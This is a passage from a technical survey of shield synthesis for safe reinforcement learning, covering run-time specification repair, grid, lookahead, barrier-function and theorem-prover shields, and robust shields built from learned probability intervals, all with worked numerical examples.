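If the environment breaks an assumption, the "if" part of the specification is false and the guarantees lapse. Georgescu and colleagues therefore check the step-by-step assumptions while the agent runs and revise the specification when one fails. For the mine pump, a repair goes as follows:

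1. High water and methane occur together. The monitor detects that assumption 2 has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Here it can simply drop assumption 2.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still satisfy the guarantees. It can't, because guarantee 1 now requires the pump to be on and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. The tool returns a strategy with which the environment can force a violation.
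4. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken guarantee 1. The pump now has to run after high water only if there was no methane.
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield, and the agent resumes.

Step 4 requires someone to judge whether flooding or pumping in methane is more dangerous, because the formulas don't rank the two. Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 because they judge pumping in methane to be highly dangerous. Their repaired shield therefore allows the mine to flood while methane persists. Weakening guarantee 2 would also remove the contradiction, but the shield would then run the pump in methane.

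Each repair leaves both the assumptions and the guarantees either unchanged or weaker. The shield therefore becomes valid in more environments, but it may guarantee less in each.

### Adaptive shields against static ones

Georgescu and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on the mine pump for 200,000 steps while assumption 2 held, then tested them where it could fail. They counted an episode as a success if it satisfied the repaired guarantees throughout.

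| Controller | Average test reward | Successful test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with a static shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with an adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |

The static shield let the agent's own choice through whenever the guarantees conflicted. Conflicts were rare, and the agent spent 99% of its time in the winning region, but one violation was enough to fail an episode. The fixed controller met the guarantees but earned much less reward, because it didn't learn.

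None of the mine pump agents had a static shield computed from the repaired specification, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of repair at run time from the benefit of having the right specification. A second experiment separates the two using the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The original specification assumed that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the test, consumption doubled once the oxygen level fell to 48.

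The static shield from the original specification failed in every test episode. The adaptive shield and a shield repaired in advance both succeeded in every episode, with average rewards of 59 and 76. This difference may be due to chance, since each had only five training runs and the standard errors were 20 and 14. Two methods that constrain the expected cost instead of blocking actions also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but their average rewards were only 20 and 22.

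The repair removed the requirement to rescue divers at the two deepest of four levels, because the submarine can't get there and back on one tank of oxygen. A full tank holds 64 units, which last 32 steps at the doubled rate. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so a round trip to the third level, at a depth of 68, takes 34 steps. A round trip to the second level, at 44, takes 22. The success rates cover only oxygen, so they don't show whether the agents kept rescuing the divers still within reach.

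The full *Seaquest* specification has no separate clause requiring that the oxygen never run out. The rescue goals imply this requirement, because a submarine without oxygen can't move and so can't rescue anyone. If a repair had removed all four rescue goals, it would also have removed this requirement.

### Requirements about numbers

The specifications so far use statements that are either true or false, such as "the water is high". To write "the force is at most twice the speed", engineers have to divide the numbers into ranges by hand. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) automates this step. In LTL modulo theories, the basic statements of linear temporal logic can be comparisons from a mathematical theory, such as integer arithmetic.

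In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the agent responds with an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the agent responds to the 10 with 11. The earlier 5 requires y to be above 9 and the 10 requires it to be at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value.

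To build the shield, an algorithm replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations are possible. For example, when x is below 10, y can't be both above 9 and at most x. Standard synthesis can then solve the resulting game. At run time, the shield translates the numbers into truth values and checks whether the winning region permits them. If not, a solver finds a y that satisfies a permitted combination, and can look for the one closest to the agent's choice.

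On 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, computing an output took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the earlier method. Rodríguez and colleagues' method covers safety properties in theories where an algorithm can decide the formulas involved. No shield exists if the requirement is unrealisable, a problem that *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses.

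In this approach, the formula also serves as the safety model. The example puts no limits on x, so the shield works for any sequence of integers. But if a requirement depends on how fast a vehicle can brake, for instance, the engineer has to write the braking limits into the formula. Otherwise, the shield may rely on a deceleration that the vehicle can't achieve.

### Putting a price on interference

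Some goals have no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A traffic light that makes drivers wait slightly too long does no serious harm, and constantly correcting it would defeat the purpose of a trained controller. A quantitative shield therefore minimises penalties for both poor performance and interference. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) applies this idea to traffic lights, using a separate shield at each junction and a Markov decision process as the model.

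The designer can combine the costs as λ · (interference) + (1 − λ) · (performance), with λ between 0 and 1. Suppose each changed command costs 1, each car costs 1 for every step it waits, and λ = 0.8. Each changed command then adds 0.8 to the total and each step a car waits adds 0.2, so changing a command is worthwhile only if it saves more than four steps of waiting, summed over all cars. If a faulty controller never gives the farm road a green light, the waiting cost keeps growing, and changing its commands becomes worthwhile.

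Choosing the replacement action involves a similar trade-off. In a cruise-control task, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared several rules for choosing the replacement with picking a permitted action at random. The rule designed to minimise interventions reduced them by 15% but raised the task's cost by 4%. The rule designed to minimise the task's cost lowered it by 5% but increased interventions by 29%.

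Weighing costs this way has the same weakness as penalising accidents, so collisions belong in a strict safety requirement. The trade-off also depends on the traffic probabilities in the model and on which costs the designer includes. For example, if the designer counts only waiting cars, a pedestrian can wait forever without adding to the total cost.

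## How are shields built for systems too large or too continuous to analyse in full?

Engineers can avoid examining every state of a very large or continuous system individually by grouping states into cells, searching only the near future, or testing each action against a recovery plan, a set of reachable states or a proved formula. These methods may block more safe actions, limit the guarantee to a few steps, or add computation to every decision.

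Even a modest system can be too large to analyse, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The drone in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues has six variables, which give a trillion states if each variable takes 100 values. At a million states per second, a single pass takes more than 11 days, and doubling the resolution of all six variables makes the pass 64 times longer. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best shielding methods could handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Continuous variables such as height and speed take infinitely many values, so the algorithm for safety games can't handle them without simplification.

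### Dividing a continuous world into cells

One simplification is to treat all states within a small region as a single state. Brorholt and colleagues describe this method in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* and illustrate it with a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if the ball is at least four metres high. Each bounce reduces the ball's speed by a random amount between 3% and 15%. The safety requirement is that the ball never comes to rest, and the state consists of its height and velocity. The shield is built and used as follows:

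1. The engineer divides the plane of heights and velocities into equal square cells.
2. For each cell and action, a program finds every cell the ball could be in 0.1 seconds later, from any starting point in the cell and with any random outcome.
3. The program marks a cell as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe.
4. It solves the safety game on the cells. The agent chooses an action, and the environment player chooses among the cells found in step 2.
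5. At run time, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state and permits the actions that win from there.

Steps 2 and 3 ensure that every move of the real ball has a counterpart in the game, so a strategy that wins the game also keeps the real ball safe. The guarantee covers only the moments when the agent acts, so the model must also record anything bad that happens in between. The ball model does this with a "stopped" state that the ball can't leave.

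The game also contains moves that the real system can't make, which makes the shield stricter. Suppose the cells are one metre wide and a car moves 0.1 metres towards a wall at each step. From some points in each cell, the car would cross into the next cell in one step, so the environment player can move it a whole cell per step, ten times its real speed. If the cells are too coarse, the agent may lose the game from the start even though a safe policy exists. Smaller cells reduce this problem, but more of them are needed.

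### Calculating or sampling the transitions

Step 2 is the hardest part. For systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes, no algorithm can always determine exactly which cells are reachable. A program can calculate a set certain to contain all the reachable cells, which preserves the guarantee but takes a long time. Brorholt and colleagues propose a faster alternative: simulate the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where the simulations end. They tested the resulting shields with an agent that picks actions at random, because a trained agent might rarely choose actions the shield must block. The table compares sampling with JuliaReach, a tool that calculates such enclosing sets.

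| Cell width | How the transitions were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Test found a violation |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No violation in a million episodes |
| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | No violation in a million episodes |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Found no safe strategy from the start |
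| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

Sampling was about 130 times faster on the same grid of 3.6 million cells, but it can miss transitions, so its guarantee is only statistical. Brorholt and colleagues conclude from the test episodes, with 99% confidence, that at least 99.9999% of the ball's episodes are safe. That figure seems slightly too high, since a million episodes without a violation support a lower bound of about 99.9995%, which they give for their other models.

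A shield can pass such a test even though its transitions are incomplete. For a voltage converter modelled on a grid with cells of width 0.05, two samples per dimension produced a shield that passed. With three or four samples, the program found more transitions and could find no safe strategy on that grid. On a finer grid, all three sample counts produced shields that passed.

Sampling also takes much more computation as variables are added, because n samples per dimension mean nᵏ samples per cell in k dimensions. The industrial oil pump model had the most dimensions of those tested, and computing its shield with four samples per dimension took 5 hours and 23 minutes, although its grid had only 1.1 million cells.

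### Making the grid practical

*Uppaal Coshy* builds this method into Uppaal, a tool for modelling timed systems. Users no longer have to write the sampling code for each model, but they still make decisions that affect safety. For example, if they leave a variable out of the grid, every simulation starts with that variable at its initial value. If the variable affects the motion, the simulations may miss dangerous transitions.

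Users also have to decide whether the tool treats states outside the grid as safe or unsafe. For example, a falling ball can exceed the highest speed the grid covers. If such states count as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast, to keep it within the grid. By default, the tool reports an error when a simulation leaves the grid.

A table with millions of cells may not fit on a small controller. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the speed below 3?". The compressed shield permits exactly the same actions as the original.

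*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reduces the number of cells by changing the variables before dividing them. A ball in free flight changes height and velocity, but its total energy stays the same, so it crosses fewer cell boundaries on a grid that uses energy as one axis. The safety guarantee carries over to the original system. In extreme cases, a simple grid works in the new variables where none would in the old ones.

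### Analysing the next few steps at run time

Most states in a large system never occur in practice, so a shield can save work by analysing only those the agent might reach soon. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that have some time between decisions. Their test case is a two-player version of the video game *Snake*, in which each player steers a snake through corridors and chooses a direction at every crossing. The shield works while the snake is moving:

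1. When the snake enters a corridor, the shield builds a small Markov decision process. It contains the positions both snakes could occupy when this snake reaches the next crossing, and in the h steps after that.
2. For each way out of the crossing, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within those h steps.
3. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the directions whose risk is too high compared with the safest one, using the ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues.

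If the other snake turns before then, the shield can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities.

The result is a bound on the risk of each action over the next h steps. It holds only if the model gives the right probabilities for the opponent's turns. An opponent that suddenly plays more aggressively could make a corridor much more dangerous than the shield estimates.

With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every calculation in the test took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes. Calculation time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly depends on the length of the snakes, even though longer snakes can lie on the map in far more ways. Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a ten-step shield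 in advance for a similar game, but that calculation happens only once, whereas an online shield has to calculate again at every decision.

Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee that the calculation finishes before the snake reaches the crossing, so they recommend online shielding only where the agent can safely wait. That may include a factory robot in a corridor, but it excludes an aeroplane in flight.

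The same study tested what happens when the shield is removed after training. Deep Q-learning agents trained with a reward that encouraged them to cut off the opponent, and then played 1,000 games with and without a shield:

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

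All three agents won about equally often with the shield on. When it was off, the agents trained with a shield did worse than the agent trained without one, and the penalty only partly reduced the difference. This supports Alshiekh and colleagues' advice to keep a shield on after training.

### Using an emulator as the model

Some systems can be simulated exactly, but nobody can write their rules down as a manageable model. Atari 2600 games are an example. The console's 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of memory alone have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 such games, including "don't lose a life" and "don't let the gun overheat". All six trained agents they tested violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

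One shield for console games uses the emulator, the program that imitates the console, to try out actions before the agent takes them. It first simulates the agent's choices for H steps. If these stay safe, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the shield goes back and tries other actions, looking for a safe path of H steps. If it finds one, it permits the first action on that path and repeats the search at the next step. If no safe path exists, it lets the agent's original choice through.

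In the worst case, the shield has to try nᴴ paths, where n is the number of actions and H is the number of steps searched. The console has 18 actions, so a five-step search could involve about 1.9 million paths. The search usually takes much less computation, because the agent's first choice is often safe and the shield stores unsafe paths from earlier steps.

The shield guarantees that the agent never takes an action that makes a violation within H steps unavoidable if a safer action exists. The shield only needs to find one safe path because the games are deterministic once they have started. In some versions of the test environment, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, the agent might not be able to follow that path.

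With a five-step search, the shield ensured that the agents satisfied all "shallow" properties, which a player can satisfy by reacting within ten frames. One example is avoiding overheating in the shooting game *Assault*, where the agent only has to stop firing in time. But the short search helped little with the other properties. In the longer version of the paper, which counts 43 properties, an agent trained with deep Q-learning violated 26 of them in every test run, both with and without the shield. In *Bowling*, for instance, a throw that misses all the pins is decided hundreds of frames before the miss, which is further ahead than any practical search can look.

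### Keeping a recovery plan

A short search can guarantee safety indefinitely if it ends in a state from which a known policy is always safe. The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, uses this idea. It combines an advanced controller, such as a reinforcement learning agent, with a simple controller that engineers have verified for a certain region of states. It switches to the simple controller whenever the agent's next action would take the system out of that region.

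Engineers using Simplex calculate the region in advance. Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani developed for reinforcement learning, avoids this by testing the recovery at run time. In the online shielding paper, Könighofer and colleagues describe the test, which amounts to the following steps:

1. The shield predicts the state after the agent's proposed action.
2. It simulates the backup policy from that state for up to k steps.
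3. If the simulated run stays safe and reaches a state where the backup policy can remain safe forever, such as a parked car, the agent's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead.

Suppose the car on the short road now moves continuously. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the agent chooses an acceleration once per second. The backup policy is to brake as hard as possible, which stops the car from speed v in v²/10 metres.

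The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 25 metres from the obstacle, and the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². After one second, the car would have moved 11 metres and reached 12 m/s. It would then need 14.4 metres to stop but have only 14, so the shield rejects the action and brakes. If the obstacle were one metre further away, the shield would let the car accelerate.

This guarantee holds indefinitely if the backup policy can recover from the starting state. The shield allows the agent's action only if recovery remains possible afterwards. If the shield rejects an action, the backup policy continues the recovery that the shield has already checked. Each check takes k simulated steps regardless of how many actions exist, so it avoids the exponential growth of a full search.

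But the prediction has to be accurate. If the real car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 12.5 metres instead of the predicted 10, and the shield may start braking too late. Shuo Li and Bastani developed a robust version in 2020 for systems with random disturbances.

A shield of this kind is also stricter than necessary if the backup policy is poor. When a car could steer around an obstacle but its backup policy only brakes, the shield rejects every action that would require steering. (Learning a better backup policy from data is possible, but it weakens the guarantee.)

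### Recovering without giving up the task

Replacing a rejected action with full braking is safe, but it often interrupts the task more than necessary. With 25 metres available, the car in the continuous example could have kept its speed or even accelerated gently. If it accelerated at 1.8 m/s², it would travel 10.9 metres in the next second and then need 13.9 metres to stop, a total of 24.8 metres.

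*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee et al., 2024) therefore adds a planner. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches for a short sequence of safe actions that also advances the task. It uses the agent's neural network to estimate rewards beyond the end of this sequence. The agent learns from the planner's actions, so it gradually needs the shield less.

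The safety guarantee is the same as before, because the planner may only use actions from which the backup policy can still recover. Banerjee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward a recovery can lose compared with the best possible one. This bound shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. In their experiments, the trained agents rarely needed the shield and earned more reward than those trained with several existing methods. The drawback is that planning takes time after each rejection.

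### Correcting an action with reachable sets

A recovery test checks whether an action is acceptable but does not provide a way to correct an unacceptable one. Projecting an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one corrects it, but requires a description of all the safe actions.

One way to obtain it is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after an action, whatever the disturbances. Suppose slopes and wind can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. If a car at 10 m/s accelerates at 1 m/s² for one second, it travels 10.4 to 10.6 metres and reaches 10.8 to 11.2 m/s. In the worst case, it then brakes at only 4.8 m/s² and needs another 13.1 metres to stop. The action is therefore safe if the obstacle is at least 23.7 metres away.

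With more variables, reachable sets have complicated shapes. Kochdumper and colleagues (cited in Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 overview) describe them with zonotopes. A zonotope is a symmetrical shape with flat sides, such as a hexagon, which a program stores as a centre and a list of directions. This takes far less memory than a grid and makes the shape easy to stretch or rotate. Kochdumper and colleagues use a curved version that represents how the set changes with the action. An optimisation program then finds the action closest to the agent's choice that keeps the set clear of every obstacle.

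The shield remains sound if the calculated set is too large, though it then blocks some safe actions. If the disturbances can exceed the assumed limits, the real system may leave the set and the guarantee fails. Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on several simulated systems. It can handle moving obstacles and measurement errors, but the shield has to solve an optimisation problem at run time, which takes much more computation than looking up a cell.

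### Correcting an action with a barrier function

A control barrier function replaces the set calculation with a formula. It assigns each state a number h that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside. The shield permits only actions that keep h from falling too quickly:

rate of change of h ≥ −κ · h, where κ is a positive constant.

When h is large, the agent can approach the boundary. At h = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further and the system stays in the safe region. This requires every state in the region to have at least one action that satisfies the condition.

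For the continuous car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/10. At acceleration a, its rate of change is −v − va/5. With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

a ≤ 5 · (h/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, h is 10 and the largest permitted acceleration is 0, so if the agent proposes 2 m/s², the shield changes it to 0. At the same speed, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more when it is 15 metres away, and at the full 5 m/s² when it is 10 metres away. The car therefore slows down gradually instead of braking at the last moment. With several controls, such as steering and braking, the shield can usually find the nearest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem, which ordinary processors can do quickly.

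The formula assumes that the shield can correct the action at any instant. At 25 metres and 10 m/s, it permits an acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s², but the recovery test showed that holding even 2 m/s² for a full second is unsafe. A controller that acts once per second would need a stricter condition. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system also takes expertise, and a function that assumes stronger brakes than the real ones gives no guarantee.

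### Proving which actions are safe

A theorem prover is a program that checks mathematical proofs. It can show that a rule holds for infinitely many states at once, without a grid or a simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) use a theorem prover to build shields for systems that obey differential equations. They express the safety requirement in differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about programs that control continuous motion.

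For a car that chooses its acceleration every T seconds, the rule might be that it may accelerate at A only if

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b),

where b is its braking strength. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before its next decision, and the last one is the distance it then needs to stop. For a car at 10 m/s with T = 1, A = 2 and b = 5, the required distance is 25.4 metres, which agrees with the recovery test. The engineer proves the rule once for all speeds, distances and braking strengths. At run time, the shield only has to insert the current numbers into the formula.

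Fulton and Platzer also check whether the model still fits the real system. After each step, a monitor compares the observed state with those the model allows. If the car brakes fully for one second from 10 m/s, its speed should fall to 5 m/s or less. If its speed is still 7 m/s, the brakes are weaker than in the model, and the proof no longer applies. The agent then stops pursuing its task and tries to return to states that the model describes correctly. By contrast, the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues build from a safety game permits every action once the model has failed.

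The monitor can't detect a fault before it has an effect. It can't detect the weak brakes until the car brakes, and by then the car may be too close to the obstacle to stop. Fulton and Platzer tested their approach on a simulated car that follows another at a safe distance, and found that the agent kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

According to Könighofer and colleagues, later work extended the method to cases where nobody knows the right model in advance. Engineers prove several models correct, and the agent selects among them as it gathers data. Könighofer and colleagues consider the need to choose the state variables by hand a major drawback of this work. A further extension trains a program to find dangerous objects in camera images, so that the proved rules can use the objects' positions.

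### Calling the shield only where the agent might fail

Even a reliable shield may be too slow to run at every step. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation time by finding out in advance where a trained neural network is already safe. They trained more than 250 agents for each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five for each. On the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs for which each of them would act unsafely.

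Their method has five steps:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates which ones are safe.
2. A verification program called Marabou tries to prove that the network acts safely everywhere in each region that seems safe. If it finds a counterexample, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, but this only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.
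4. The regions can be converted into a compact logical formula. In the experiments this was slightly slower than checking the regions directly, so Corsi and colleagues left it out.
5. At run time, the shield runs only when the input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

In Particle World, episodes took 31 to 40 times as long with a shield that ran at every step as with no shield, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. The new method reduced the slowdown to 13 to 22 times, and for one agent from 40.0 to 14.1 times. On the second task, in which a robot crosses an unknown area, it reduced the slowdown from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times.

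Some of the remaining overhead comes from checking which region the input is in. One robot needed the shield in only 1.3% of its steps, yet its episodes took 1.6 times as long as without a shield.

The guarantee matches the full shield's only if the verification in step 2 is complete. In Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors. Corsi and colleagues skipped it for the robot to save time, so the evidence that this agent is safe outside the unsafe regions comes from sampling. The proofs also apply to only one fixed network, so the method is better suited to use after training.

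### How the methods compare

In the table, h, H and k are numbers of steps, and n is the number of actions.

| Method | Model needed | Guarantee | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with calculated transitions | Equations with bounded disturbances | No violations | One lookup |
| Grid with sampled transitions | Simulator | Statistical, based on test runs | One lookup |
| Online shielding | Markov decision process, including other agents' behaviour | Limited risk over the next h steps | Risk calculation that grows exponentially with h |
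| Bounded prescience | Exact, deterministic simulator | No avoidable violation within H steps | Up to nᴴ simulated paths, often only one |
| Simplex architecture | Model for verifying the backup policy | No violations | One check against the verified region |
| Model predictive shielding | Accurate simulator and a backup policy | No violations | Up to k simulated steps |
| Dynamic model predictive shielding | The same | No violations | Up to k simulated steps, plus planning after a rejection |
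| Reachable sets | Equations with bounded disturbances | No violations if a safe continuation always remains | Set calculation and optimisation |
| Control barrier function | Equations and a valid barrier function | No violations if corrections are fast enough | Small optimisation problem |
| Theorem prover with a monitor | Equations and a proof | No violations while the model fits | A few formulas |
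| Verification-guided shielding | Formal requirement and a fixed neural network | Same as the full shield, if verification is complete | Region check, and the shield where needed |

The guarantees of no violations in the table hold only if the disturbances have a known limit. This is a strong assumption for wind, because the normal distribution, a common model, gives a positive probability to gusts above any limit. Suppose an engineer sets the limit at a strength that the wind exceeds with a probability of one in a million per step. A drone that makes ten decisions per second would then meet a stronger gust about once every 28 hours of flight on average, and the shield would not guarantee its safety during that gust.

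## What remains of the guarantee when the model must be learned from data?

When engineers learn the safety model from data, a shield can still keep the probability of an accident below a limit, but only if the learned model covers the real probabilities. Any finite data set can be misleading, so the guarantee must also include the probability that this happened. Shields that consist of a trained neural network generally have weaker guarantees, which hold only after unlimited training or under conditions that are hard to check.

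### How an underestimate makes a shield unsafe

Suppose the slip probability of the car on the short road is unknown. An engineer estimates it by letting the car make 20 test moves and dividing the number of slips by 20. If the true probability is 0.3, as on the icy road, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 should block accelerating from speed 1 with four free cells, because the risk is 0.3² = 0.09.

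If the car happens to slip at most four times in the 20 moves, the estimate is 0.2 or less and the calculated risk is 0.04 or less, so the shield permits the acceleration. This happens in about 24% of such test series, even though the engineer's calculation is correct.

Suppose a larger model contains ten actions like this one, each with its own unknown probability and its own 20 tests. The chance that the shield wrongly permits at least one of them is about 93%. Overestimates for other actions don't offset these errors, because an agent that maximises reward will tend to find the unsafe shortcut that the shield permits.

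A rarer hazard can be missing from the learned model entirely. If the true slip probability is 0.1, the car doesn't slip at all in about 12% of test series. The estimate is then zero, and the shield lets the car accelerate with only three free cells, even though the true risk is 0.19.

### Computing the shield for the worst case

The remedy is to replace each estimate with an interval that very probably contains the true value, and calculate every risk using the worst values in the intervals. A Markov decision process (MDP) with intervals in place of exact probabilities is an interval MDP. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which gives each action a set of possible probability distributions.

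There are several ways to calculate the intervals. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality. After N observations, it puts a margin of

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

on either side of the estimate, where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and is narrower in the example below. The table shows what each method gives for the acceleration with four free cells if the car slips in a tenth of its test moves and δ is 0.05.

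| Test moves | Highest slip probability (Hoeffding) | Worst-case risk | Highest slip probability (Clopper–Pearson) | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.317 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.236 | 0.056 | 0.176 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.196 | 0.038 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding shields both block the acceleration after 20 test moves. After 100, only the Clopper–Pearson shield permits it. If the true slip probability is 0.1, the true risk is 0.01, so the data is needed only to reduce uncertainty about the slip probability.

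The worst case is sometimes the lowest slip probability. If the car has to reach the obstacle before a deadline, for example, slipping helps it. With more than two outcomes, a program can find the worst case by giving each outcome its lowest probability and then assigning the remainder, riskiest outcome first. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.01 to 0.05, to a state of risk 0.1 with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and otherwise to safety with probability 0.6 to 0.9. The lowest values add up to 0.71. Of the remaining 0.29, 0.04 goes to the crash, 0.2 to the risky state and 0.05 to safety. The worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08. The shield repeats this calculation at every step of the usual recursion for risk.

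Outcomes that never appear in the data cause a further problem, because the interval for an unseen outcome's probability still reaches slightly above zero however often the engineer has tried the action. Without further assumptions, the shield would have to allow for a small chance that the car jumps from anywhere straight into the obstacle. Galesloot and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also offer the alternative of assuming that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known value. If p_min is 0.05 and an action has had the same outcome 72 times in a row, the engineer can conclude with the confidence used in the table that no other outcome exists. The data can't confirm p_min, so a hazard rarer than p_min may remain outside the model.

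### A guarantee with two probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build on the 2025 risk-budget shield, in which the agent divides a permitted accident probability among the possible next states. In the robust version, the new budgets must average no more than the current budget under every distribution the intervals allow. If the car slips in ten of 100 test moves, it therefore needs a budget of 0.031 instead of 0.01 to accelerate with four free cells.

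Their theorem for unknown environments has two layers:

```
With probability at least 1 − ψτ over the data,
    every policy that obeys the shield
    violates the safety requirement with probability at most p.
```

Here p is the accident limit, τ is the accepted error of a single interval, and ψ is the number of transitions that need an interval. τ is multiplied by ψ because the shield may fail if even one interval misses the true value.

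Covering many transitions at once takes relatively little extra data per action. In the car example, a Hoeffding interval with an error probability of 0.05 is narrow enough to permit the acceleration after about 121 observations. If the model has 10,000 transitions and the total error probability may be 0.05, each interval is allowed 0.000005. Each action then needs about 420 observations, because the interval's width depends on the error probability only through its logarithm.

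With an accident limit of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the overall probability of an accident in a single run is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. But the 5% chance that the data were misleading is shared by every run that uses the shield. If they were misleading, the probability of an accident may exceed 1% on every run, and a company that installs the shield in 10,000 drones will have the same fault in all of them.

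Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield isn't needlessly strict. Any policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals has a counterpart behind the shield with almost the same return, provided the simplified states used by the shield don't merge different histories. A policy that is safe for the true probabilities but not for the worst ones in the intervals becomes available only as the intervals shrink.

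### Point estimates against intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs and *Pac-Man*. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state, then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation behind four shields. One shield used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. Only one of the interval shields was given the list of which transitions exist.

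The shield with point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Its agents still frequently earned high rewards, for instance in *Pac-Man*, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would not have noticed the problem. Both interval shields met the required level at every sample size where they existed. Their agents earned lower rewards as a result when data were scarce, but the shields came close to the shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples increased.

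With very few samples, there was sometimes no interval shield. In the slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the accident limit in the worst case. The lack of a shield is inconvenient, but it shows that the data are insufficient, whereas a point estimate always produces a number.

The experiments are too small to test the theorem's guarantee precisely. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation changes the measured safety rate by almost seven percentage points, and the results are averages over only three training runs. The results clearly show that point estimates can fail, but they couldn't reveal whether a robust shield slightly exceeded the limit.

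### Learning from a fixed record

A simulator that can start in any state makes it easy to sample every action. But often the only data is a record of how an earlier controller, the baseline, behaved, and no further experiments are allowed. Learning from such a record is called offline reinforcement learning. One of its methods, safe policy improvement, looks for a policy whose return is very probably at least about as high as the baseline's. "Safe" here refers to the return, so the new policy may repeat the baseline's accidents.

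Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to two methods of this kind. One of them, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever the record contains too few examples of an action. With the shield, it works as follows:

1. A program calculates a Hoeffding interval for each possible transition from the record.
2. It computes the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state before the goal, for every action in every state.
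3. It removes the actions above the threshold from the baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the actions that remain.
4. SPIBB improves this shielded baseline, using only permitted actions and copying the baseline where data are scarce.

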